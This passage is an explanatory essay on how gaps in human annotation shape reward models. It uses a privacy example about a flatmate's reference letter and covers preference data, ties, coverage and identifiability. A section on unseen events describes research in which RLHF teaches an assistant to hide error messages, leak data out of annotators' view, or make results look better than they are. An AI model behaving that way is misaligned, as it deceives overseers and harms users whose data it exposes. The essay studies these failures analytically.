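# Missing annotations and learned indifference in value learning

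## What labels record, and what it means for a model to be indifferent

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people care about from their choices, ratings and stated judgements, and to build systems that act on the result. To make chatbots, its most familiar product, developers first train a large language model to predict text from a huge corpus. They then adjust it using judgements about which answers are better, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply these judgements are called annotators. They follow an annotation scheme, which is the set of questions, categories and instructions that determines what they can record about an item.

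An answer can be better or worse in many respects, such as helpfulness, accuracy, tact, and respect for other people's privacy. Each of these is a value dimension, and no annotation scheme covers every value dimension. A model that learns from labels may therefore become insensitive to something nearly everyone cares about, or sensitive to it in the wrong direction, because the labels don't record it. Which happens depends on the form of the data and on why the dimension wasn't recorded.

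### Preferences, norms and rubrics

A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with two or more candidate answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. It was more accurate, included a caveat and was longer, and a record of only which answer won does not show which of these differences mattered.

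Developers often collect finer judgements than they use. Annotators may use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers reduce even the eight-point ratings to a binary signal before training a model on them. The chosen answer also only has to be better than the alternative shown, as Lambert points out, so both answers can be wrong or indiscreet.

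A norm dataset pairs descriptions of actions or situations with moral or social judgements. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from sources such as an advice column and two Reddit forums. Crowd workers wrote "rules of thumb" for these situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers then labelled the resulting 292,000 rules on 12 fixed attributes, including legality, cultural pressure, expected agreement, and the "moral foundations" of a theory in social psychology (care, fairness, loyalty and so on). A worker who thought a rule depended on privacy could say so in its wording, but none of the 12 attributes was for privacy.

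Norm datasets are used directly to train models. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged Social Chemistry with two other datasets to fine-tune language models. One of the other two was ETHICS, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as having more than 130,000 scenarios that cover justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

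A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a weighted list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the answer's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-written yes-or-no criteria each. The mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. A criterion that is absent from the list adds nothing to the sum, so as long as the grader sticks to the list, the reward ignores whatever its writers left out.

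Suppose a landlord wants a reference for a user's former flatmate, and the user asks a chatbot to draft it. Answer A is fluent and persuasive, and it mentions the flatmate's debts and depression. Answer B is plainer and keeps to the rent record. Let h stand for helpfulness and p for respect for the privacy of third parties, people who are discussed in a conversation but take no part in it. The annotators' only instruction is to pick the more helpful answer, so the preference data has labels for h but none for p.

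### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. Developers train it on preference labels until it gives any answer a single score, which later training maximises. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 makes A the choice 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

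L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

over the n recorded pairs. A pair costs 0.11 if the model gave the actual choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. The language model, now called the policy, then writes answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise their expected score. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a starting model, keeps it near where it began.

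The formula depends only on differences between scores. If the score is a weighted sum, r = w_h·h + w_p·p, the probability of a choice depends on w_h·Δh + w_p·Δp, where Δ marks the difference between the two answers. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude more generally that comparisons can identify only those parts of a reward model that change the difference between two scores.

### Five reasons for the same silence

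If a finished dataset has no label for privacy, and the choices in it don't seem to depend on privacy, there are at least five possible explanations.

1. People judged the value unimportant. They noticed the flatmate's debts in answer A and gave them no weight. Silence is then real evidence. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* builds on this idea with a mushroom-picking task: someone who likes a mushroom for its colour and shape may thereby reveal that its weight does not matter to them. The inference is only as good as the person's opportunity to mention weight.
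2. People judged the two answers equal on it. Had answer B mentioned a drinking problem, annotators who care a good deal about privacy might have counted the two disclosures as equally bad and let the prose decide.
3. People found the answers incomparable. One was more helpful and the other more discreet, and they had no rate at which to exchange the one for the other. The form required a choice, so they made one.
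4. Nobody asked. When Zeng and Mai merged their sources, the ETHICS entries had no moral-foundation ratings, because the annotators of ETHICS had never faced that question. The merged file stored "None" in those fields. A trained classifier then filled them in, so that the finished entries carry ratings no person gave.
5. The answers never differed on it. If every pair in the dataset is equally discreet, annotators can care about privacy as much as they like and their choices will not show it.

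Only if people judged privacy unimportant would a weight of zero be the right lesson to draw.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference measurable if the candidate answers vary on that dimension, so that a dataset could reveal it, and expressed if the recorded labels do reveal it. When the answers never differ on a dimension, a preference about it is not measurable. What is measurable therefore depends heavily on how the developers generated the answers. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, were both told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ in substance, for instance in whether they mention the environment.

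Even when answers vary in some feature, labels can show no overall preference about it for different reasons. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, a clear preference. Making the advice depend on the user's own circumstances changed the win rate by only one point. Annotators may not have cared about this, or some may have liked it and others disliked it, so that their preferences canceled out in the average. Movva and colleagues predicted choices in this dataset better when they gave individual annotators their own weights, so differences in taste could explain any average near zero.

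### What a forced choice hides

Equal and incomparable answers are the hardest pair to tell apart, because most interfaces require people to pick a winner. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models the difference by measuring the reasons for each answer separately. In this model, s⁺ is the weighted strength of a person's reasons for A, and s⁻ is that of their reasons for B. If s⁺ + s⁻ falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent, as one might be about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is large but the difference s⁺ − s⁻ is small relative to it, the person is in conflict.

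A person with reasons of 0.02 on each side is indifferent, and a person with reasons of 0.40 on each side is conflicted, but the difference between the sides is zero for both. A Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so it predicts that each person has a 50% chance of choosing either side. Flanigan and Si prove that models of this kind are the special case of their model in which the thresholds are zero and what a person wants in one case never depends on what happens in others.

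Conflict seems common, at least where the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and eight showed it on at least two of the three choices. That rate may not hold for chatbot answers, most of which matter far less to the person comparing them.

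How much harm the forced choice does depends on how undecided annotators choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out the benign case, in which annotators who see a tie pick at random. The learned score differences then shrink towards zero but keep their order. By their formula, if annotators see about two fifths of pairs with a true difference of 1 as ties, the measured difference is 0.77. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it forbids people to declare two options incomparable. That seems too strong if annotators pick at random, but more plausible if their picks follow a pattern. Suppose annotators torn between A and B always choose the more helpful answer, because the instructions mention helpfulness. Their records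 would then match those of people who do not care about privacy at all. Flanigan and Si simulated undecided people choosing in lexicographic, biased or random ways, and found large losses of accuracy on some measures and modest losses on others.

### The small-improvement test

A tie button would help with shrunken differences, but it would record equal and incomparable answers the same way. Philosophers have a test for distinguishing the two. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, illustrate it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. Many people find that it isn't,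 which implies that the original careers were not equal. The encyclopedia calls such options incommensurable.

The same test works on the flatmate's reference. If an annotator cannot choose between A and B, we can replace A with A+, the same letter with a better closing sentence. If the annotator now prefers A+ to B, the original pair was probably a tie. If the annotator agrees that A+ is better than A but still cannot rank it against B, the difficulty is in weighing helpfulness against privacy, which a better closing sentence does not resolve.

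Philosophers dispute what the test proves. Some think that one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other, but that our words are too vague or our knowledge too limited to show which. Ruth Chang holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". The dispute matters little for a dataset, where the important question is whether a trivial change to an option would change the choice.

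A more serious practical difficulty is that a person can remain indifferent after a small improvement to one option. In Flanigan and Si's model, this happens when the improvement is too slight to lift the total evidence over a threshold, so the lack of a preference afterwards doesn't show that the person was conflicted. In the example above, suppose the threshold for indifference is 0.1 and a decision needs a lead of a fifth of the total evidence. An improvement worth 0.02 to A then settles neither pair, while one worth 0.1 settles the 0.02 pair in A's favour and leaves the 0.40 pair in conflict. To distinguish indifference from conflict, the improvement has to be big enough to notice but small compared with what is at stake.

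Ordinary preference data don't record why someone chose one option over another. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, observes that a record of someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona could reflect a plain preference, an arbitrary pick between incommensurable options, or a preference formed by deliberating over a hard choice. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would solve this, since respondents would first have to understand the concept. Economists are somewhat more hopeful. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choice behaviour may reveal whether a person is indifferent or indecisive, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) studied the problem experimentally, though it called the problem challenging. The two positions are compatible because a planned series of choices can carry information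 that a single forced choice lacks, and preference datasets consist mostly of single forced choices.

### Learned indifference

All five silences concern people and the questions they were asked, whereas learned indifference is a property of the trained model. A model is indifferent to a value that people care about if its score does not change when that value changes. For example, it is indifferent to privacy if it gives the same score to any two answers to the same prompt that differ only in p. In the weighted sum above, that means w_p = 0. This definition does not imply that the model has an opinion about privacy, and it does not specify how w_p came to be zero.

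The answers being compared must "match in everything except p" because other differences can also affect the score. If the more helpful answers also tend to be more indiscreet, indiscreet answers will tend to score higher even when w_p is zero, because helpfulness drives the score. A fair check is to delete the debts and the depression from answer A without changing its helpfulness, then compare the scores before and after. The result may also depend on the kind of disclosure, since a leaked diagnosis can change a model's score when a leaked address does not.

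An unlabelled value does not necessarily get a weight of zero. If p never differs within a pair, w_p drops out of the loss, and weights of 0, 2 and −2 fit the labels equally well, so something other than the labels has to determine the weight. When does a gap in the labels produce indifference, and when does it leave the model with its initial weight or a weight of the wrong sign?

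## Where a value drops out of the data

Someone writes a prompt, a model writes answers to it, a form asks a question, an annotator reads and chooses, a file stores the choice, and an engineer cleans the file. Respect for the flatmate's privacy can disappear at any of these steps, and the finished dataset looks much the same whichever step it was. Movva and colleagues describe the process as a product of three distributions. With x for the prompt, A and B for the answers and c for the choice, it reads

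Pr(x, A, B, c) = Pr(x) · Pr(A, B | x) · Pr(c | A, B, x).

The data distribution factors into the distribution of prompts, the distribution of answers to a given prompt, and the distribution of labels given both. A model can learn about privacy from a dataset only if some prompts involve an absent person, some pairs of answers to those prompts differ in what they reveal, and annotators' choices depend on that difference.

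### Prompts that never raise the issue

The Community Alignment dataset shows how researchers can have good reasons to leave prompts out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes its 233,319 comparisons, collected from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators wrote some of the prompts, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated the other 1,146 in English, which professionals translated. The researchers told the model to avoid mental and physical health, politics, misinformation, human rights and several other subjects. These precautions are sensible for a public dataset, but they also exclude many of the conversations in which a leaked diagnosis would matter.

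The annotators' own prompts could reintroduce such subjects, since annotators were invited to talk about work, religion, family or politics. But they were also instructed to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them. A careful annotator would probably omit other people's details too, so the model would have nothing to disclose. The rule protects annotators' privacy, but it may make it harder to learn how much they care about other people's privacy.

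### Answers that all lean the same way

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a model several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this produces answers that express different values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as autonomy and diversity).

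The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for advice on public speaking. Every prompt came with four answers: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and Llama's default answer. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of these sets. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices into a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension. Most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

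Then 21 language models answered the same prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end than the balanced answer did. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the quadrant that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

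That 41% should be read with caution, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so many people were content with what a model would have written. Zhang and colleagues point out that the default often gave people two options on the secular or self-expressive side. When they counted those choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant group in each country still leaned towards survival values. With those choices included, the share of people the models matched would probably be higher, though still well below 100%.

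The important figure for a preference dataset is how often a set of four answers includes at least one that expresses a given value. With ordinary sampling, this rate averaged 15% across models for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Changing the temperature didn't reliably raise these rates, because answers with different wording can still express the same values.

Sampling more answers per prompt is a poor remedy. If each answer independently has a chance q of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one traditional answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. If q is the same for every prompt, 15% coverage corresponds to a q of about 4%. Reaching 60% coverage would then take about 23 answers per prompt, far more than an annotator can compare.

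Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They asked a single model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," so the model could make its second answer unlike its first. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

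The same arithmetic applies to the flatmate's reference. If a model writes a discreet letter 98% of the time, two independent letters will differ in discretion in only about 4% of pairs (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). A request for one discreet letter and one candid letter would make nearly every pair informative. A request for "diverse values" might not, because the model could write a warm letter, a formal one, a pious one and a blunt one that are all equally discreet. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage only on the two survey dimensions, so how much their method helps with other values is an open question.

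### What four training methods could learn

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the missing variety affects trained models. They took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. GPT-4o then judged the answers on one chosen value alone, labelling whichever showed more of it as preferred.

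They used these labels to adapt two Llama models in four ways. Prompt steering puts ten preferred answers into the model's instructions without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, here with the judge as its reward. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found more of the target value in the adapted version of the larger model than in the original, so 50 means no change.

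| Target value and method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompt steering | 50.5 | 51.6 | 58.5 |
| Traditional, SFT | 50.2 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Traditional, SFT + DPO | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Traditional, SFT + GRPO | 61.6 | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| Survival, prompt steering | 43.3 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Survival, SFT | 52.2 | 60.0 | 78.4 |
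| Survival, SFT + DPO | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| Survival, SFT + GRPO | 57.3 | 62.2 | 88.4 |

An annotator with a single-minded preference for traditional values could barely change the model using ordinary candidate answers. One reason is that when the judge ranked several answers equally, the researchers arbitrarily marked one as preferred. If all four answers are equally secular, the file still contains a label, but it gives the model no information about traditional values.

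Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary samples, which is slightly too strong. With PRISM's answers, win rates for survival values were 60% to 62%, so the models picked up some of the preference. They also report gains from negatively correlated sampling across all methods and values, but prompt steering the smaller Llama model towards survival values did worse on the new answers (42.8%) than on PRISM's (49.4%). The GRPO comparison is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers often used a stronger penalty on ordinary samples to stop the model collapsing, which also holds it closer to its starting point. The SFT and DPO comparisons don't have this problem for the values in the table, and they show the same large gains.

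### Listing what a dataset can measure

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who knew which dimensions they were looking for, Movva and colleagues wanted to find out what varies in a dataset without choosing the dimensions in advance. Their method has three steps.

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
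2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs. Movva and colleagues discard the feature if these judgements don't correlate significantly with its measured strength.
3. They fit a statistical model that predicts annotators' choices from each feature while controlling for length. The result is the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival.

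The first two steps yield the measurable preferences, and the third yields the expressed ones. The first two need no labels, so a developer can check whether privacy ever varies before paying anyone to annotate.

Answers in PRISM differ mainly in style and engagement. Declining to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and giving substantive information about abortion raised it by 11. In Community Alignment, the answers differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget travel, or practical steps rather than advice about mindset. PRISM can therefore show whether people want an answer about religion, but it contains much less evidence about which religious outlook they want the answer to have.

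A value's absence from the list of features is weaker evidence than its presence. When Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. The shorter list could easily leave out a difference that occurs in 4% of pairs. Audits that search for a fixed list of values, by contrast, can find only what is on the list.

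### A value that annotators did label

Sustainability in Community Alignment is a different case from privacy. Sustainability varies between answers in 13% of pairs, and the 34-point drop in win rate shows that annotators responded to it. The labels are complete, but it is difficult to know what they mean.

Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Someone who asks for help with something else and gets a paragraph on eco-friendly options may reasonably prefer another answer. The request for diverse values may have produced some of these digressions. A reward model trained on the choices could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask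 about it. The fault would lie in the prompts, because sustainability matters in too few of them, but it would appear as a negative weight learned from the labels.

Movva and colleagues estimate that the effect of sustainability varies between annotators, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22 on their scale. If the effects are normally distributed, as their model assumes, about one annotator in ten favoured answers that emphasised sustainability.

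In LMArena, a dataset of votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, often when the alternative was unsafe. A reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%. The original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, rather than learning nothing about safety.

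### The question and the reading

Even if the prompt is about the flatmate and the two letters differ in discretion, the annotator still has to answer the question on the form. Community Alignment told people to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests. Other projects ask which answer is more helpful. Annotators can consider the flatmate's privacy in either case, but they aren't asked to, and the flatmate is neither the user nor the annotator.

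Annotators may also never reach the sentence about depression. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 300 people online, and three judged each pair. The interface blurred the text except near the mouse cursor, so the cursor's path showed roughly which words each person read. The instructions told people to read both answers carefully and decide which was more helpful.

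Annotators often made up their minds before the end of an answer. The words they skipped clustered towards the ends of answers, and they skipped more words in the answers they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the ones they chose (15.6). They spent measurable time on only 55% of the words, though this figure overstates the skipping because readers pass over words like "a" and "the" very quickly. Having to uncover text with a mouse also slows people down, which might make them skip more than usual or concentrate better. The researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items, where annotators would presumably skip most, so the overall direction of the bias is hard to estimate.

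de Langis and colleagues found no link between how much people read and whether they agreed with each other, and suggest that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of annotations. For a value that appears late in an answer, though, agreement is the wrong test. Three annotators who all stop before the last paragraph can agree perfectly about a letter that discloses a diagnosis in its last line. The dataset then records their preference for the whole letter, including the part they didn't read.

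### Events the annotator cannot see

When an assistant can run programs and search the web, much of its work happens out of sight, so an annotator who reads every word of the text may still miss something. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in that situation. In the paper's model, annotators compare what they believe happened, given what they saw, rather than what happened, so RLHF ends up rewarding behaviour for how it looks.

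Suppose an assistant writes the flatmate's reference and, in some runs, also sends the flatmate's file to an outside company. Annotators see only the letter. If they think such leaks happen one time in ten, they judge every run by

0.9 · G(no leak) + 0.1 · G(leak),

where G is the true value of a run. With enough data, ordinary RLHF gives both kinds of run the same score, so it is indifferent to the leak even if every annotator would be appalled by it. Knowing the annotators' beliefs doesn't fully solve the problem. If G(no leak) were higher by 1 and G(leak) lower by 9, the sum would be the same, so these labels can't distinguish the two possibilities. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that leave the labels unaffected the ambiguity. They prove that it vanishes in some settings, but that in others it is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad results.

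Hidden events can also produce a weight of the wrong sign. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can suppress error messages while installing software. If annotators take the absence of errors as a sign of success, they prefer the run with the hidden failure, and the assistant learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations are deterministic, a policy that is best by such labels but not truly best must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both.

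Later work describes the gap in terms closer to h and p. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people value a run by adding up its features, each with its own weight. An annotator uses the features they believe are present, so a choice between two answers depends on

w_h · Δĥ + w_p · Δp̂,

where the hats mark beliefs. If annotators believe that no run ever leaks anything, Δp̂ is always zero and w_p drops out, however much the runs really differ. This suggests an amendment to the idea of a measurable preference: the answers have to differ in a way that annotators notice. A difference that an autoencoder finds in the text may be one that annotators never reached, or didn't have the expertise to recognise.

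Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if annotators' beliefs vary enough across the cases they see to cover every combination of features that can occur. For the flatmate, that would mean including some cases in which the leak is visible. Their result assumes that the developer knows how annotators form beliefs, which nobody knows in detail. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to approximate it, but have not yet tested this.

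Annotators can fail to foresee what matters, just as they can fail to perceive it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever annotators are seriously uncertain, including about what will happen later. An annotator can see that the letter mentions debts without foreseeing that the landlord will pass it on. More labels won't necessarily help. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related case in which the learner has to infer a hidden state, such as a user's intentions. In their bound on the error in the learned reward, one term shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while another depends on how wrong the learner's model of the hidden state is. Extra comparisons don't reduce that second term.

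### What the file keeps

Even when annotators notice the disclosure and weigh it, the data may not preserve their judgement. The simplest example is a tie, which some datasets let people declare but analysts may then discard. Movva and colleagues leave ties out when they estimate expressed preferences. For PRISM, where annotators rank several answers, they compare only the best with the worst. For Reddit data, they keep a pair only if the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

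Discarding ties exaggerates the measured differences between answers, whereas random forced choices shrink them. In the model that Liu and colleagues use in their work on ties, if A's true score exceeds B's by Δ,

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + θe^−Δ) and P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + θe^Δ),

and the remaining cases are ties. The number θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. If Δ = 1 and θ = 3, A wins 48% of the time and B wins 11%. Discarding the ties leaves A with about 4.4 wins for every win by B, which corresponds to a measured difference of 1.47.

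The distorted scale matters less than which pairs disappear. Annotators are likely to declare a tie when one letter is clearly more helpful and the other clearly more discreet. Those pairs contain the best evidence of how much helpfulness people would give up for privacy. Without them, the dataset consists mostly of easy cases, in which one letter is better in both respects or the two are equally discreet. (Annotators who abstain altogether leave a different kind of gap, with no label to discard.)

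Averaging loses information even when the form asks about privacy. Suppose annotators rate each letter from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and privacy. Letter A gets 9, 8, 9 and 3, and letter B gets 6, 8, 6 and 8. The averages are 7.25 and 7, so the file records that A won. Anyone who sees only that record cannot tell that annotators found a serious breach of privacy in A. The average also counts one point of privacy as equal to one point of clarity, a weighting no annotator chose. Movva and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, that merges its attributes into a single comparison.

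Files also often omit who made each choice. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey of RLHF that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If a fifth of annotators always choose the discreet letter and the rest always choose the helpful one, the pooled record shows the helpful letter winning 80% of the time, just as it would if everyone moderately preferred it. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and no record of individuals, so nobody can tell from the file which explanation is right. Published papers seldom supply this information. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most of their methods sections report no statistics on agreement between annotators.

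Cleaning removes annotators as well as errors. Zhang and colleagues dropped more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks, and they required written explanations in English so that auditors could read them. Annotators over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Such losses can remove a value if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Among the annotators who stayed, Movva and colleagues found only one feature whose effect differed significantly by age, a preference for prose over lists, but the effect of sustainability differed by country and political leaning. Movva and colleagues also removed all prompts that weren't in English, so the 34-point penalty comes from about a third of the dataset, and annotators who wrote in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi had no influence on it.

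## What weight an unlabelled value receives in a reward model

The simplest way to follow an unlabelled value through training is to return to the weighted sum of helpfulness and privacy, now written

r = a·h + b·p,

and ask what happens to b. Suppose that people who thought carefully about an answer would value it at 2h + p. The right weights are then a = 2 and b = 1, but no one has labelled p. Depending on the data, b can stay where it started, settle at zero, take its sign from a correlation with helpfulness, or keep a leaning that the model had before it saw any preferences.

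Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in small steps that lower the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, each step adds to b the learning rate times

(1/n) Σ (1 − σ(a·Δh + b·Δp)) · Δp,

where Δ is the preferred answer's value minus the other's. The factor before Δp is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make. A pair can therefore move b only if its two answers differ in p.

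### When every pair is equally discreet

If Δp is zero in every pair, the loss doesn't depend on b. Its gradient with respect to b is therefore zero, so b never changes, however many pairs there are.

Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Since nothing in the data counteracts this, decay eventually brings b to zero and makes the model indifferent to privacy, but the process can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, both common in fine-tuning, each step removes one ten-millionth of b. A run of 10,000 steps removes about 0.1% of b, and halving it would take about seven million steps, so a short run leaves b almost unchanged even with decay.

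A weight is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves for one family of linear models that the weights are identifiable exactly when the differences between compared items span the whole feature space. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives an equivalent test: two sets of weights predict the same choices exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every contrast in the data.

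The undetermined direction can also be a mixture of values. Suppose the letters do differ in privacy, but Δp = −0.5·Δh in every pair. The predicted choices then depend only on a − 0.5b. If annotators follow 2h, the weights (2, 0), (1, −2) and (3, 2) all fit equally well. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the line b = −0.5a, and it ends at (1.6, −0.8), where the model rewards disclosure although no annotator did.

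Weights are in one respect easier to identify than a separate score for each answer. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so separately estimated scores could not be put on one scale. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) points out that a linear model can still be identifiable in this situation because all the items share the same weights. A few informative pairs about flatmates could therefore help a model score letters about colleagues. How far this extends is uncertain, and *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that comparisons are meaningful only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons.

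*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a constant added to every score can't be inferred from choices, because choices depend only on the differences between scores. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of single answers, but it can matter a great deal in a task with many steps.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. People compared pairs of short paths, and one learning method assumed that they preferred the path with more points. If both paths last three steps, adding 2 points to every step adds 6 to both totals and leaves the comparison unchanged. But each move now earns a point instead of losing one, so a vehicle trained on this reward may score higher by driving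 around forever than by finishing. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule out such a reward, and the researchers suspected that their randomly generated paths lacked these pairs.

The researchers added 50 pairs in which one path reached the goal in fewer than three steps and the other did not finish. The learned rewards then produced near-optimal behaviour more often, for every dataset and amount of training data they tried. A second learning method, which evaluates paths by how far they depart from the best decisions and doesn't have this blind spot, performed about the same with or without the extra pairs. This suggests that the improvement came from correcting the blind spot and not just from having more labels. However, the researchers computed the 50 labels from the true reward, and labels from people would be noisier, so the experiment shows what ideal labels could do.

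For the flatmate's reference, the remedy is to add pairs of equally helpful letters that disclose different amounts. If 50 such pairs differ by 1 in p, and annotators give privacy its full weight of 1, the standard error of b is about 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish a weight of 1 from 0.

### When annotators judge only helpfulness

Now suppose that the letters differ in privacy, independently of helpfulness, but the form asks only which is more helpful. Annotators follow the instruction, so their choices depend only on 2h. Pairs that differ in p now move the estimate of b toward zero, because discreet letters win no more often than equally helpful indiscreet ones. If Δh and Δp each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of b is about 0.08 after 1,000 pairs and 0.008 after 100,000. As the number of pairs grows, the estimate approaches (2, 0), and the data seem to rule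 out the correct privacy weight of 1 with increasing certainty.

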